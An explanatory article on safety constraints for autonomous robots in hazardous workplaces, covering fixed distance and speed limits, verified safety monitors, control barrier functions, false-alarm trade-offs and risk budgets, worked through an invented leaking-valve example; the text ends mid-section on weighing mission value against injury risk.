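# Safety constraints for autonomous systems in hazardous settings: caution, mission goals and human override

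## What a safety constraint is and how it comes to conflict with a mission

A safety constraint is a stated condition on what an automatic system may do, meant to keep people from harm. For example, a robot may be required to stay two metres from any person. The mission objective is the task the system is sent to do, such as closing a valve or surveying a tunnel. Engineers build both into the same machine, and it can usually satisfy both. This is harder in hazardous places, where people can be harmed by the machine, by their surroundings or by the failure of the mission. A constraint that protects them from the machine may leave them exposed to the other two dangers.

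### The settings and the people in them

Much of the published British practice comes from nuclear sites, where robots survey spent-fuel ponds and photograph rooms too radioactive for people to enter. Mulvana (2024) describes a robotic glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling nuclear material) that would assist with work that now needs highly trained operators. The people at risk on such a site are mostly co-workers, who could receive a radiation dose if a robot broke something. In mines and on offshore plants, co-workers share narrow passages with heavy machinery and flammable gas, and if an accident traps them, rescuers go in after them. A spacecraft's crew depends on automatic systems for breathable air, and nobody can reach them quickly if those systems fail. In a combat aircraft, the safety constraint governs the machine carrying the pilot.

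In disaster response, safety centres on protecting the rescuers themselves. Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, reported in April 2026 on a trial in an empty shopping unit, where drones, a robot dog and wheeled vehicles looked for contamination, took samples and sprayed decontaminant while their operators kept a safe distance. Bystanders are harder to plan for because nobody has trained them or told them that a robot is nearby. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies. A group discussing railway inspection there raised the problem of trespassers, whom systems under human control can often handle better than autonomous ones.

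Another of the workshop's cases was the inspection of pier poles, a job that divers do today. If robots take it over, completing the mission is itself a safety measure, because divers no longer have to do the work. In *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper, Matt Luckcuck, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and three staff members of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, use the same reasoning. They ask developers to first automate the tasks that harm workers, even where this costs more. So caution is often a reason to carry out the mission, and leaving a robot idle is not obviously safer.

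### From a possible injury to a switch

In the UK, a company that wants to run a robot on a nuclear site needs a safety case. *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* defines this as "a logical and hierarchical set of documents" that describes the risk in terms of the site's hazards and sets out the reasonably practicable measures against them. The law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the company must take every reasonable measure to reduce them. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) finds only limited examples of artificial intelligence in operational use under this regime, particularly where the AI supports a safety-related function.

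*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) considers a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond where spent fuel lies under more than ten metres of water. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and Sellafield Ltd, which runs the UK's largest nuclear site, commented on the work.

The analysis begins with the injury, here a dose of radiation, and works back to the hazard, a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Anderson and Dennis list several hazards: splashing from the propellers, a broken-down robot that nobody can retrieve, an explosion of hydrogen at the pond's surface, and a collision with the pond or its contents. From experience of such ponds, they estimate that a collision would result in a dose below 2 millisieverts, roughly what a person receives from natural background radiation in a year. The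 size of the dose determines how much protection the hazard deserves. They note that the same strategies would be adequate for doses up to 20 millisieverts, and that a good hazard analysis also keeps engineers from building unnecessary protection.

Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that an analyst can identify hazards only after establishing what the system can do by itself, where it will do it, and in what sequence of actions and events. For example, if an airport shuttle's forward laser sensor fails, the danger depends on whether the shuttle is crossing a junction, passing pedestrians or standing in a car park. They also warn against listing every conceivable object in the surroundings, and would add detail only where the safety analysis calls for it.

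From the hazard follows the constraint: the robot must not strike the pond wall or the fuel. Engineers can treat a constraint as a hard limit, which the system may never trade against its objective, or as a soft limit, which it may break at a stated cost. Either way the sentence is useless to a machine until somebody turns it into a quantity that a sensor can measure. The 2021 white paper gives an example, a buffer zone around a physical barrier. The software stops the robot at the edge of the zone, and the designers size the zone from the robot's reaction and braking time at full speed. In elementary mechanics, a robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, needs

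*d = vt + v²/2a*

to come to rest. The constraint says "do not touch the wall", while the threshold says "brake when the wall is *d* away".

Finally, a component has to act on the threshold. Anderson and Dennis surround their robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. A more sophisticated robot might have steered round the obstacle, but the device's simplicity lets engineers make strong claims about how it behaves and how often it fails. It is a primitive safety monitor, a separate component that watches the main controller and blocks or changes unsafe commands. Anderson and Dennis's alternative pairs the robot's image classifier with an independent collision sensor, such as sonar, and passes the result to a set of explicit rules that can order an evasive turn. Engineers could check those rules by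 mathematical proof, but the pair judged in 2023 that the languages and tools for doing so were not ready for nuclear use.

They also say they could make no safety claim about the image classifier itself. Luckcuck and his co-authors had taken a similar position two years earlier, saying they would never connect a learned classifier directly to a motor and would put a simpler "governor" that is easier to analyse between the two.

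### The leaking valve

An invented case shows how a safety constraint can conflict with a mission. A valve in a gas plant is leaking toxic gas, and the operators send in a robot to close it. A maintenance worker is still inside, and the robot's safety constraint requires it to stay at least 2 metres from him.

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1 metre and a second and a half to stop. In that time, a worker walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second may cover another 2.25 metres. To always stay at least 2 metres from him, the robot has to begin stopping when he is 5.25 metres away. At 0.2 metres per second, that distance falls to about 3.2 metres, but the journey takes five times as long and the gas keeps escaping. Whoever picks the speed, and with it the threshold, is therefore already making a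 trade-off between the mission and caution.

If the worker stands 1 metre from the valve, the robot cannot reach it without breaking the limit, so the limit and the task conflict. They would conflict even if the pipe carried cooling water and waiting led only to a wet floor. Most everyday complaints about over-cautious machines involve conflicts of this kind, and a company can often settle them by accepting the delay.

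The plant has another safety constraint, that no person may remain in air above a certain concentration of gas, and the reading near the worker is climbing towards that limit. The robot will break the distance limit if it advances, but waiting will let the gas exceed its limit. Engineers call this situation infeasible because no available action satisfies every constraint. Declaring both limits hard does not create an action that meets them. The robot also has no obvious safe state, a condition it can enter and hold without endangering anyone, because standing still leaves the valve open. There may have been a way out a few minutes earlier, when the operators could have asked the worker to step back. He would have done so unless he was trapped or dazed. Infeasible situations often develop from ones that had a solution, so part of the engineer's job is to act while a good option remains.

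Then the worker waves the robot on. The distance limit exists to protect him, and he wants it set aside. He may know something the sensors don't detect, such as that he can press himself flat against the wall. He may also be wrong about the reach of the robot's arm, or the gas may already have impaired his judgement. The opposite could also happen, with a frightened man ordering the robot back while the control room watches the gas reading rise. In both cases the limit conflicts with the wishes of the person it protects, and somebody must decide whether his signal counts as an override, meaning a human action that stops the system, takes control of it or sets aside one of its limits.

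Existing guidance fits this scene only in part. The white paper would let people near a robot only after its developers have shown that it "cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures". That rule is sensible for planning a workplace, but here the worker is already present, and the rule does not cover harm that the robot fails to prevent. The white paper also asks for a mission definition that names the hazards of the surroundings, so the analysis should cover the gas, but it does not say which limit should give way.

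*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, comes closer. It includes an argument that a company might make for an AI system: the system may cause a hazard, but the risk is acceptable because the system prevents or reduces larger ones. A company could argue this for the valve robot if it had numbers for both risks.

### Needless stops and missed dangers

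The example so far has assumed perfect sensing of the worker's position, but real sensors make two kinds of error. In a missed detection, the robot keeps working even though the worker is inside the limit. In a false alarm, the robot stops because its sensors mistake something else, such as a coat on a hook, for a person. A protective intervention like this, when there is no real danger, is called a nuisance activation. If designers lower the threshold so that the robot stops on weaker evidence of a person, it will miss fewer people but have more false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

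Adding a sensor still leaves a trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. In the more sophisticated pond robot, a warning from either the classifier or the collision sensor triggers avoidance. Suppose each misses one obstacle in ten and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear paths, and their errors are independent. Together they miss only one obstacle in a hundred, but they raise false alarms on nearly 10% of clear paths.

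The problem is worse when danger is rare. Suppose one approach in a thousand is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous approaches and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. In a thousand approaches, it will make about one justified stop and ten needless ones. Most of the stops that people working beside it see will be mistakes, even though the monitor is rather good by laboratory standards.

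How much of each error to accept depends on how much harm each one does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of lift doors, which must almost never fail to detect a person. False alarms matter less there, because people can nearly always take the stairs. The paper contrasts this with Auto GCAS, a system that pulls a combat aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its designers had to make false alarms very rare, since one pilot indicated that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Anderson and Dennis have the same worry about their whiskers, which operators might ignore or disable if the whiskers tripped too often.

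ONR describes the balance as one between efficiency and safety. This fits its example of software that looks for defects in components, where a false alarm creates extra work and a miss puts a flawed part into service. It is a poorer fit for the gas plant, which has no equivalent of the stairs. A needless stop there prolongs the leak, so a false alarm, like a miss, can injure the worker.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) provides a way to measure this. Safety gain is the difference in safety between the system with its monitor and the same system without it. Residual hazard is the remaining difference between the monitored system and an ideal one. The two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. Availability cost measures how much useful function the monitor removes. It is roughly the reverse of permissiveness, the amount of useful behaviour a monitor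 still allows. When analysts score each threat between 0 and 1, safety gain runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people are less safe with the monitor than without it. Safety gain could be negative for a monitor that kept the valve robot away from a worker while gas built up around the worker, but only if the analysts had counted the gas as a threat. If they had counted only collisions, the valve left open would count as lost availability.

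Tests on robots run by learned models suggest that the tolerable rate of false alarms can be very small. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that stop a robot and reset it when a task seems to be failing. In one test the monitor caught 88% of failures. Given how often the robot failed and how late the alarms came, using the monitor was better than never intervening only if it interrupted no more than 1.01% of the runs that would have succeeded. It interrupted 7.25% of them, so the operators would have done better never to intervene. The 1% figure does not carry over to a plant with people in it, because the study counted only resets and lost time, and nobody was in danger. The method does carry over, because a designer still has to weigh the harm from intervening against the harm from failure, rather than choose in advance a false-alarm rate that looks acceptable.

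Tighter limits also have a drawback when every alarm is correct. Adelard points out that a narrow operating envelope is easier to monitor but gives up some of the system's benefit. Its examples of such limits include geofences and interlocks on cooling-system valves.

### Four views of what the robot should do

Defenders of fixed limits hold that the robot must always keep its distance from the worker, even if that stops it from reaching the valve, because a limit that can be relaxed under pressure fails when people most need it. Those who weigh the risks compare the chance that the robot injures him with the chance that the gas does, and let the robot pass if the total stays within a risk budget, the largest probability of harm allowed over a whole mission. Advocates of ranked rules want engineers to decide beforehand which limits give way to which, so that the robot only has to follow the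 ranking. Those who put human authority first would leave the decision to the worker, or to a colleague who can speak for him, and have the robot carry it out.

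## The case for fixed limits that the mission may never cross

The case for fixed limits starts with the difficulty of verifying the software that steers a modern robot. This software builds maps, recognises objects and plans routes, and much of it works with probabilities or has learned from examples. Nobody can read through such a program and prove that it will never drive into a worker. Testing is not enough either. To show with 95% confidence that a robot harms someone less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours of operation without a harmful failure, which is some 340 years of continuous running for one robot. A change to the software may invalidate that record. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about some self-driving cars, whose required accident rates are too low for road testing to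 demonstrate. In that case, they consider it natural to add a safety monitor that works independently of the main controller.

A fixed limit can be enforced by a simple monitor. To keep a robot two metres from any person, the monitor needs a distance reading and a brake, but no information about the mission or its urgency. Engineers can examine all of the monitor's logic, and a regulator can read it. Their conclusions still hold after the main controller is updated, because they don't depend on it. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014) build their method on this reasoning in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*. They consider fault-free software hardly attainable in a complex robot, so they make the monitor solely responsible for safety and give it its own sensors, computing and means of intervening.

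If the mission can override a limit, something has to estimate how much the mission is worth at that moment and how dangerous it would be to go closer. In the gas plant, that estimate would come from software that nobody could verify, in conditions where its readings are least reliable. A faulty gas sensor that read too high could then send the robot towards the worker. Under a hard limit, the same fault cannot bring the robot closer to him than the limit allows. A hard limit also gives him one rule about the robot that he can learn and rely on without knowing what it has calculated about the gas.

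### Zones and speeds

The simplest limit is a boundary on a map. A mine with driverless haul trucks can mark off the roads they use, keep people on foot out, and have the trucks stop when somebody enters. Enforcing this rule requires only the trucks' positions and a reliable way to detect a person entering, however complicated the route planning is. An exclusion zone protects people by keeping them away from the work, but the worker in the gas plant is already standing next to it.

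Speed rules allow people and robots to share a space. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) takes two of them from international standards and writes them as software interlocks between the controller and the motors. One bars a robot in reduced-speed mode from moving its hand or tool faster than 250 millimetres per second. The other multiplies the robot's speed by its stopping time, adds a minimum distance, and lets the motors run only while the nearest person is farther away than the total. The valve robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes 1.5 seconds to stop, so with a 2-metre minimum it could keep moving only while the worker was more than 3.5 metres away. This rule has no separate term for the person's walking speed, so a designer would have to allow for it in the minimum distance. The earlier calculation, for a worker walking towards the robot, gave 5.25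 metres.

Woodman and colleagues also set a confidence threshold for each rule that uses sensors. The separation rule permits movement only if the system is at least 75% confident in its distance reading. For rules that impose a restriction, they subtract that figure from 100%, so a robot carrying an object must slow down if it is just 25% confident that a person is present. This makes the robot more cautious when it is uncertain, but also causes more nuisance activations. The team chose the weights behind these percentages after looking at a small set of hazards, and expected to revise them. In experiments with a simulated robot, the interlocks consistently caught the faults that the team had planted in the controller.

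Designers can copy few limits directly from a standard. Woodman and colleagues found only one requirement in the American standard for industrial robots that they could turn into a rule of this kind, the same reduced-speed limit. Robot safety standards mostly described qualities the finished system should have and left the numbers to the designer.

### Limits written as formulas

A zone or speed rule describes a single moment. Other limits concern what must follow what, and engineers can write these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, start from the requirement that a robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They turn it into this formula:

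*G (too_close → F stopped)*

*G* means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and *F* means "now or at some later moment". The whole formula means that whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually stop. Because a computer can process this notation, a program called a model checker can explore every possible run of a small system and either confirm the formula or produce a run that breaks it, whereas a test samples only some of the runs.

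In Safe-ROS, Benjumea and colleagues ran ordinary navigation software from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software, on a four-wheeled inspection robot without verifying it. They added a separate safety function whose only rule is to send a stop signal if the laser scanner reports anything nearer than 5 centimetres. A third component sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It forwards every speed command unchanged until a stop signal arrives, then replaces each command with zero until the danger has passed.

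The two added components were verified separately. The model checker confirmed that whenever the safety function records that the robot is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. A proof in Dafny, a language for proving properties of programs, showed that a model of the third component lets only zero speeds through after a stop request.

The team then ran the whole robot, first in a simulated store for nuclear waste, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety function stopped it so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software to keep its routes out of unsafe areas, and even then it stopped several more times. In the laboratory, the robot drove among cones and barrels, some of which the team had moved from their mapped positions or moved while it was driving. It stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. The simulation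 supports the case for fixed limits, because the unverified software kept steering the robot too close to hazards. It also indicates that a monitor alone is not enough to complete a mission, because the robot could work properly only once its main controller planned around the limit.

The proof does not guarantee that the robot stops before it hits a barrel. The formula contains no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times, so a robot that hits a barrel and comes to rest against it would still satisfy the formula. The valve robot's brakes and reaction time let it stop within 5 centimetres only at speeds below about 0.09 metres per second. The safety function also records "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped turning. If the scanner misses the barrel, the function never records "too close" and the formula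 holds anyway.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their guarantees don't cover perception errors, delayed messages or faulty motors, and the two halves of the prototype system shared a scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. They also grant that a hardware cut-off could do what their safety function does now, much as the whiskers and relay do on Anderson and Dennis's pond robot. Software becomes worth the trouble when the safe response is more complicated than cutting the power. For example, they hope to build a safety function that guides the robot back to a door.

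### How much freedom the monitor leaves

A monitor that never let the robot move would satisfy any limit on collisions, but as Machin and colleagues write, "a vehicle whose emergency brakes are permanently engaged is useless". They therefore require engineers to show that the robot cannot reach the dangerous states and can still reach the useful ones.

Their method sorts the robot's states into three groups. Catastrophic states break the limit, warning states are one step from breaking it, and the rest are safe. The monitor acts in the warning states, either by blocking a change, such as an arm unfolding, or by forcing one, such as braking. If the speed limit is 3 metres per second, for instance, the monitor might brake the robot at 2.

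They try this on a factory robot with an arm on a moving base. Its sensors can prevent the base from hitting somebody, but not an arm that reaches out beyond the base, so the arm must not be extended when the base is moving at or above a certain speed. Three bands of speed and two positions of the arm make six states, of which one is catastrophic and three are warning states. The model checker helps them find a set of rules that works. The robot brakes if the arm is out and the speed is nearly at the limit, and it locks the arm in place if the arm is folded and the speed is near the limit or above it. The robot can still reach every state except the catastrophic one, and it loses only the ability to keep driving at just under the limit with its arm out.

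Both demands have a formula. Safety is

*AG ¬catastrophe*

and permissiveness, for each state *s* that does not break the limit, is

*AG EF s*

Here *AG* means "at every moment of every possible future", *¬* means "not", and *EF* means "there is some way to get to". In words, no possible future contains a catastrophe, and the robot can still get to *s* whatever has happened so far.

This requirement proved too strict. A delivery robot doesn't need to travel at just under its maximum speed, yet the formula rejects any monitor that prevents it from doing so. Masson, Guiochet and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, let engineers list the states that the work requires. For the factory robot these were cruising, moving slowly, having the arm out and having it folded. The computer then found a second set of rules, under which the monitor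 only brakes and never interferes with the arm. By contrast, a robot that measures the brightness of airport runway lights has to drive right up to the lamps, so it works in states that an anti-collision rule treats as warnings. A monitor that kept it out of those states would prevent it from doing its job.

Sometimes no set of rules leaves the robot free to do its work. Masson and colleagues considered a robot that must not enter a prohibited zone and a monitor that could only apply the brakes. Once the monitor had stopped the robot at the edge of the zone, the robot could never move again. They had to settle for a weaker requirement, *EF moving*, under which the robot can move until the monitor first intervenes, then waits for an operator to come and release it. This is a nuisance on a factory floor, but in a radioactive room it may mean sending someone in to release the robot.

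The limits themselves were also negotiable. The factory robot was not supposed to tilt a box beyond a set angle, but the monitor had no control over the gripper and so could not stop the robot from picking up a box at a bad angle. One solution was to waive the rule inside the storage area, where the industrial partner explained that a dropped box would not fall far. Another was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which made the original rule workable. A hard limit therefore constrains what the machine may do while it is running, but people have already traded some safety against some usefulness in setting that limit. Defenders of fixed limits can accept this, because they would rather have engineers make the trade-off in advance, with time to think and a record of the reasons, than have a robot make it during a hazardous task.

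### Barriers that slow the robot down gradually

With a simple threshold, the robot drives at full speed until the monitor brakes. A control barrier function makes the approach smoother. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state *x* so that *h(x)* ≥ 0 in safe states and *h(x)* < 0 in unsafe ones. They then require that *h* never falls faster than in proportion to its own size:

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

Far from the limit, *h* is large and almost any command satisfies the condition. At the limit, *h* is zero and the condition forbids any further decrease. A system that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition therefore stays safe. A safety filter enforces the condition by passing commands that meet it unchanged and replacing any other command with the nearest permitted one.

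For the valve robot, let *d* be its distance in metres from a worker who is standing still. The limit is 2 metres, so *h = d − 2*. If the engineers set *α* at 0.5 per second, the robot may move towards him at no more than

*0.5(d − 2)* metres per second.

Suppose the main controller keeps requesting 1 metre per second:

| Distance from the worker | Highest permitted speed towards him | Speed the filter sends |
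|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not intervene until the robot is 4 metres from the worker, and then it slows the robot down. It would allow a command to back away at any distance. The engineers also have to make sure that the robot can brake quickly enough. At 2 metres per second it needs 3 metres to stop, and at a distance of 6 metres it has 4 available. Slowing gradually takes longer, with the robot needing about six seconds to go from 4 metres to 2.1, compared with two at full speed. If the worker walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the permitted speed drops by that amount, to 0.5 metres per second at 6 metres and zero at 5. At any shorter distance the robot has to retreat, and if there is a wall behind it, there may be no permitted command left.

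Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested such a filter on a physical robot. Operating switchgear exposes electricians to equipment that may be live. A robot could take their place, but the switches often sit side by side, and an imprecise movement might catch the wrong one. In the study, a humanoid robot stood in front of two switches on a wall, with a rigid tool on its right wrist, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered its arms. Before the attempts at each standing position, the robot's head camera recorded the scene once, and software represented the switches and the wall as simple boxes. The operator chose a target, and the filter kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything else.

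The rule has the same form as the one for the valve. The gap beyond the 5 centimetres could shrink by at most 35% in each control cycle, and there were nominally 50 cycles a second. If a command broke the rule, the filter calculated the nearest set of speeds for the 14 arm joints that obeyed it. If the tool reached the boundary and the operator kept pushing, the arm returned to its starting position and stayed there until the operator recalibrated it and gave an explicit command to resume.

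The operator made twelve attempts, six from each of two standing positions. In each attempt, the operator first tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately drove the tool at the other one. The tool never operated the wrong switch or touched anything by accident, and the arm withdrew automatically in eleven attempts. The operator completed the task in ten. The two incomplete attempts came when the operator made the other switch the target, and the operator attributed both to the arm's reach.

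How much a fixed limit hinders a mission can depend on where the robot stands. The filter changed 8.45% of the operator's commands at the first standing position and 26.78% at the second, counted over the control cycles that the team treated as eligible. These figures include the deliberate pushes towards the wrong switch, so they do not measure how much the limit hindered the job. Corrections made before the tool came closest to the target are a better indication. There were none at the first position, but at the second the filter corrected commands in three of the six attempts, including 583 times in one of them. At the second position the robot stood closer to the wall, and the tool started only 12 centimetres from the neighbouring switch, compared with 28 at the first.

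In the one attempt without an automatic withdrawal, the tool slipped past the edge of one of the boxes, where the software could no longer compute the direction of the obstacle. The arm froze for 61 seconds, until the operator requested a manual return. The filter kept the commanded position at least 50 millimetres from the obstacles, but it limited the arm itself only approximately, because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands and came within 49.04 millimetres. The breach is trivial, and the margin was there to absorb it.

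The absence of wrong switches is also limited evidence, because the switches carried no current and there were no attempts without the filter to compare with. Liu and colleagues did make that comparison in a simulation of a robot pressing a button with its finger. The robot completed five of nine runs safely with the raw commands and all nine with the most detailed version of the filter. However, with a simulated version that exempted the whole target from the limit, as the filter on the physical robot did, it completed only six safely, because other parts of the hand touched the guard around the button. The physical filter also exempted whichever switch the operator had selected, so it could correct imprecise movements but would have let the tool reach a switch selected by mistake.

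### Hazards nobody listed and people the sensors miss

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) opens with an accident in July 2016, when a security robot patrolling a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler and slightly injured him. He had fallen over, and the robot could not detect him on the ground. A stricter limit on the distance from people would not have helped, because a monitor can apply the limit only to people who appear in its data.

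The methods described above mostly set this problem aside. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and leave other engineers to approximate this with duplicate equipment. The method in the switching study depended entirely on the boxes being in the right place. Liu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the panel moved and the filter kept using the old map. After a rotation of 5 degrees, the robot failed to press the button but touched nothing it shouldn't have. This is somewhat reassuring, but they ran only two simulations with an outdated map, and an error in another direction might leave the map showing empty space where the switch is.

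Fixed limits also cover only the hazards that someone has thought of. Woodman and colleagues believe that no available method of hazard analysis guarantees finding every hazard of a robot that works among people in ordinary surroundings. They drew up a checklist to catch more of them, and give the example of a user whose clothes are wet from the rain, which none of the systematic methods they had looked at would have identified. Even when a hazard has been identified, the monitor may be unable to handle it. Masson and colleagues report that the monitor for the factory robot could handle 7 of the 13 limits produced by an earlier analysis.

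The safety proof for the same robot depends on an assumption about how it is loaded. The robot carries boxes on its base and has to drive more slowly when loaded so that they do not slide off. When Machin and colleagues gave the monitor only a brake, the computer found no acceptable set of rules, because a box might appear at any moment and the monitor would have had to hold the robot to the lower speed even when it was empty. They then added the assumption that only the robot's own arm ever puts boxes on the base, and the computer found 32 sets of rules, all provably safe. A warehouse worker is likely to break the site's rules at some point and put a box on the base himself, and as Machin and colleagues point out, the proof does not cover that case.

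Defenders of fixed limits have a reasonable reply to much of this. Undetected people and unforeseen hazards defeat every kind of controller, and a controller that weighs risks will not account for a risk that nobody specified. The assumptions behind a fixed limit are at least easy to find, so engineers know which one to change after an accident. This reply is weaker when the limit itself causes harm in a situation its designers did not foresee.

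Safety rules for people often allow exceptions. In the United States, as Liu and colleagues note, the rules on electrical work generally require exposed live parts to be switched off before anyone works on them, unless that is infeasible or introduces additional hazards. Engineers can write exceptions into a robot's limits too. The factory robot, for example, may extend its arm while its base is moving very slowly. That exception is easy to add because the monitor already measures the speed, but others are harder. At the gas plant, an exception might let the robot come within 2 metres of the worker if the gas around him was about to become more dangerous than the robot. To apply it, the monitor would need a reliable gas reading, a forecast and a way to compare the two dangers, and it would no longer be a simple component that engineers could check.

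## The case for weighing risk to people against the value of the mission

Letting the valve robot approach when the gas is more dangerous than the robot requires comparing the two risks. Those who favour weighing risk think designers already make such comparisons, usually without writing them down. A collision is still possible with a two-metre limit, because the sensor can misread the distance and the worker can stumble towards the robot. Whoever chose two metres over three accepted the risk of a collision at two. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) similarly argue that there is usually some chance of a disturbance strong enough to push an aircraft out of its safe region, so passengers have to accept some risk and should be able to say how much.

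Planning for the worst case does not remove the need to weigh risk against the mission. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car whose goal was to never crash would never leave the garage. In a hazardous place, that much caution can also hurt people. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, describe a rescue robot that must either cross ground where it may get stuck or look for another route while a victim's condition worsens. A robot that planned for the worst case might find no acceptable path through the rubble.

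### A cap on the chance of harm

The simplest way to state an accepted risk is a chance constraint:

*Pr(any violation during the mission) ≤ ε*

Here *ε* is the risk budget, and the planner looks for the best plan that stays within it. Ono, Williams and Blackmore let users set separate budgets for different kinds of failure. In their example, passengers in a small automated aircraft want to fly over a scenic area and then reach their destination. The passengers allow a 1% chance of missing one of these goals, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. A user who weighs risk can therefore still limit danger to people far more strictly than mission failure.

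The planner turns the permitted chance into a distance. Suppose the valve robot's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To keep the chance of crossing a boundary at a given moment below a chosen figure, it needs these margins:

| Permitted chance of crossing | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1% | 23 cm |
| 0.1% | 31 cm |
| 0.01% | 37 cm |
| 0.001% | 43 cm |

The robot then treats the edge of the margin as a fixed limit. It may behave just like a robot with a hard limit, but its designers can explain how they chose the distance. They may also find that extra caution hinders the mission very little. In this case, 20 centimetres of extra room reduces the risk a thousandfold.

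### Dividing the budget over a mission

Small risks add up over a mission. A robot that takes a 0.01% risk at each of 20 moments may face a total of 0.2%. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, control the total with Boole's inequality, which holds even when the events are related:

*Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B)*

If the planner gives each stage *t* its own allowance *δₜ*, the mission stays within budget as long as

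*δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ ε*

They illustrate the choice of allowances with a racing driver. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner and almost none on a straight, so a good driver takes the risk at the corner. Their algorithm starts with equal allowances and plans the best path. It then takes back part of the allowance from stages where the path does not touch the safety margin and shares it among the stages where the margin limits the path. It repeats this until the plan stops improving.

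Ono and Williams tested the method in a simulation of an underwater vehicle that had to travel as close to the seabed as possible while keeping the chance of hitting it to 5% or less. An older method that spread the risk evenly produced a path with less than a 0.001% chance of a crash, thousands of times safer than required. The new method's path had a 3.7% chance of a crash and reduced the vehicle's average height above the seabed by 44%. A third method, based on random samples, went slightly lower but had an 8.5% chance of a crash, which was above the limit. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) contains a similar comparison, in which an even split left the true risk far below the allocated risk and an optimised split brought the two close together.

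Nobody was aboard the underwater vehicle, so the unneeded caution held back the mission without making anyone safer. In the gas plant, the robot gains most by taking risks near the valve where the worker is standing. An algorithm that allocates risk wherever it most helps the mission would therefore expose the worker to more of it. Designers can prevent this by setting separate risk budgets, so that the planner can freely use the budget for damage to the robot but cannot trade it for risk to the worker.

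### Harms of different sizes

A chance constraint counts a bruise and a crushed chest as one violation each. Majumdar and Pavone show what can go wrong when costs vary, using two controllers with these outcomes:

| Probability | Cost with controller A | Cost with controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 billion |

Suppose the robot compares the loss that each controller exceeds no more than 30% of the time. This figure, the value at risk (VaR), is 2 for A and 1.99 for B, so the robot chooses B. The enormous loss has no effect on the choice because it lies beyond the cut-off.

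Majumdar and Pavone recommend measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction *α* of outcomes:

*CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ*

*Z* is the uncertain cost, and *VaR_τ(Z)* is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most *τ*. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction *α* of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when *α* is 1 and approaches the worst case as *α* approaches zero. Over the worst 30% of outcomes, A has an average cost of 2.67 and B about 6.7 billion. Majumdar and Pavone consider a chance constraint suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision of any kind.

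Some recent planners use CVaR to choose how to move. *RCSP* (2026) scores each possible velocity by the expected progress towards the goal minus a multiple of the CVaR of the danger. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes software for off-road vehicles that adjusts its risk tolerance as it drives, accepting slightly more risk when the vehicle is making little progress and slightly less when it is moving fast. This may be sensible in mud, but it could be dangerous near people, because a worker standing in the vehicle's way would slow it down and so cause it to accept more risk.

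### The price of an injury

Suppose the valve robot has two routes, a short one that passes close to the worker and a long one that goes round him.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of closing the valve | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance of injuring the worker | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The short route gains 0.15 completed missions on average and costs an extra 0.00099 injuries. It is better only if an injury counts for less than

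*0.15 / 0.00099 ≈ 152 completed missions.*

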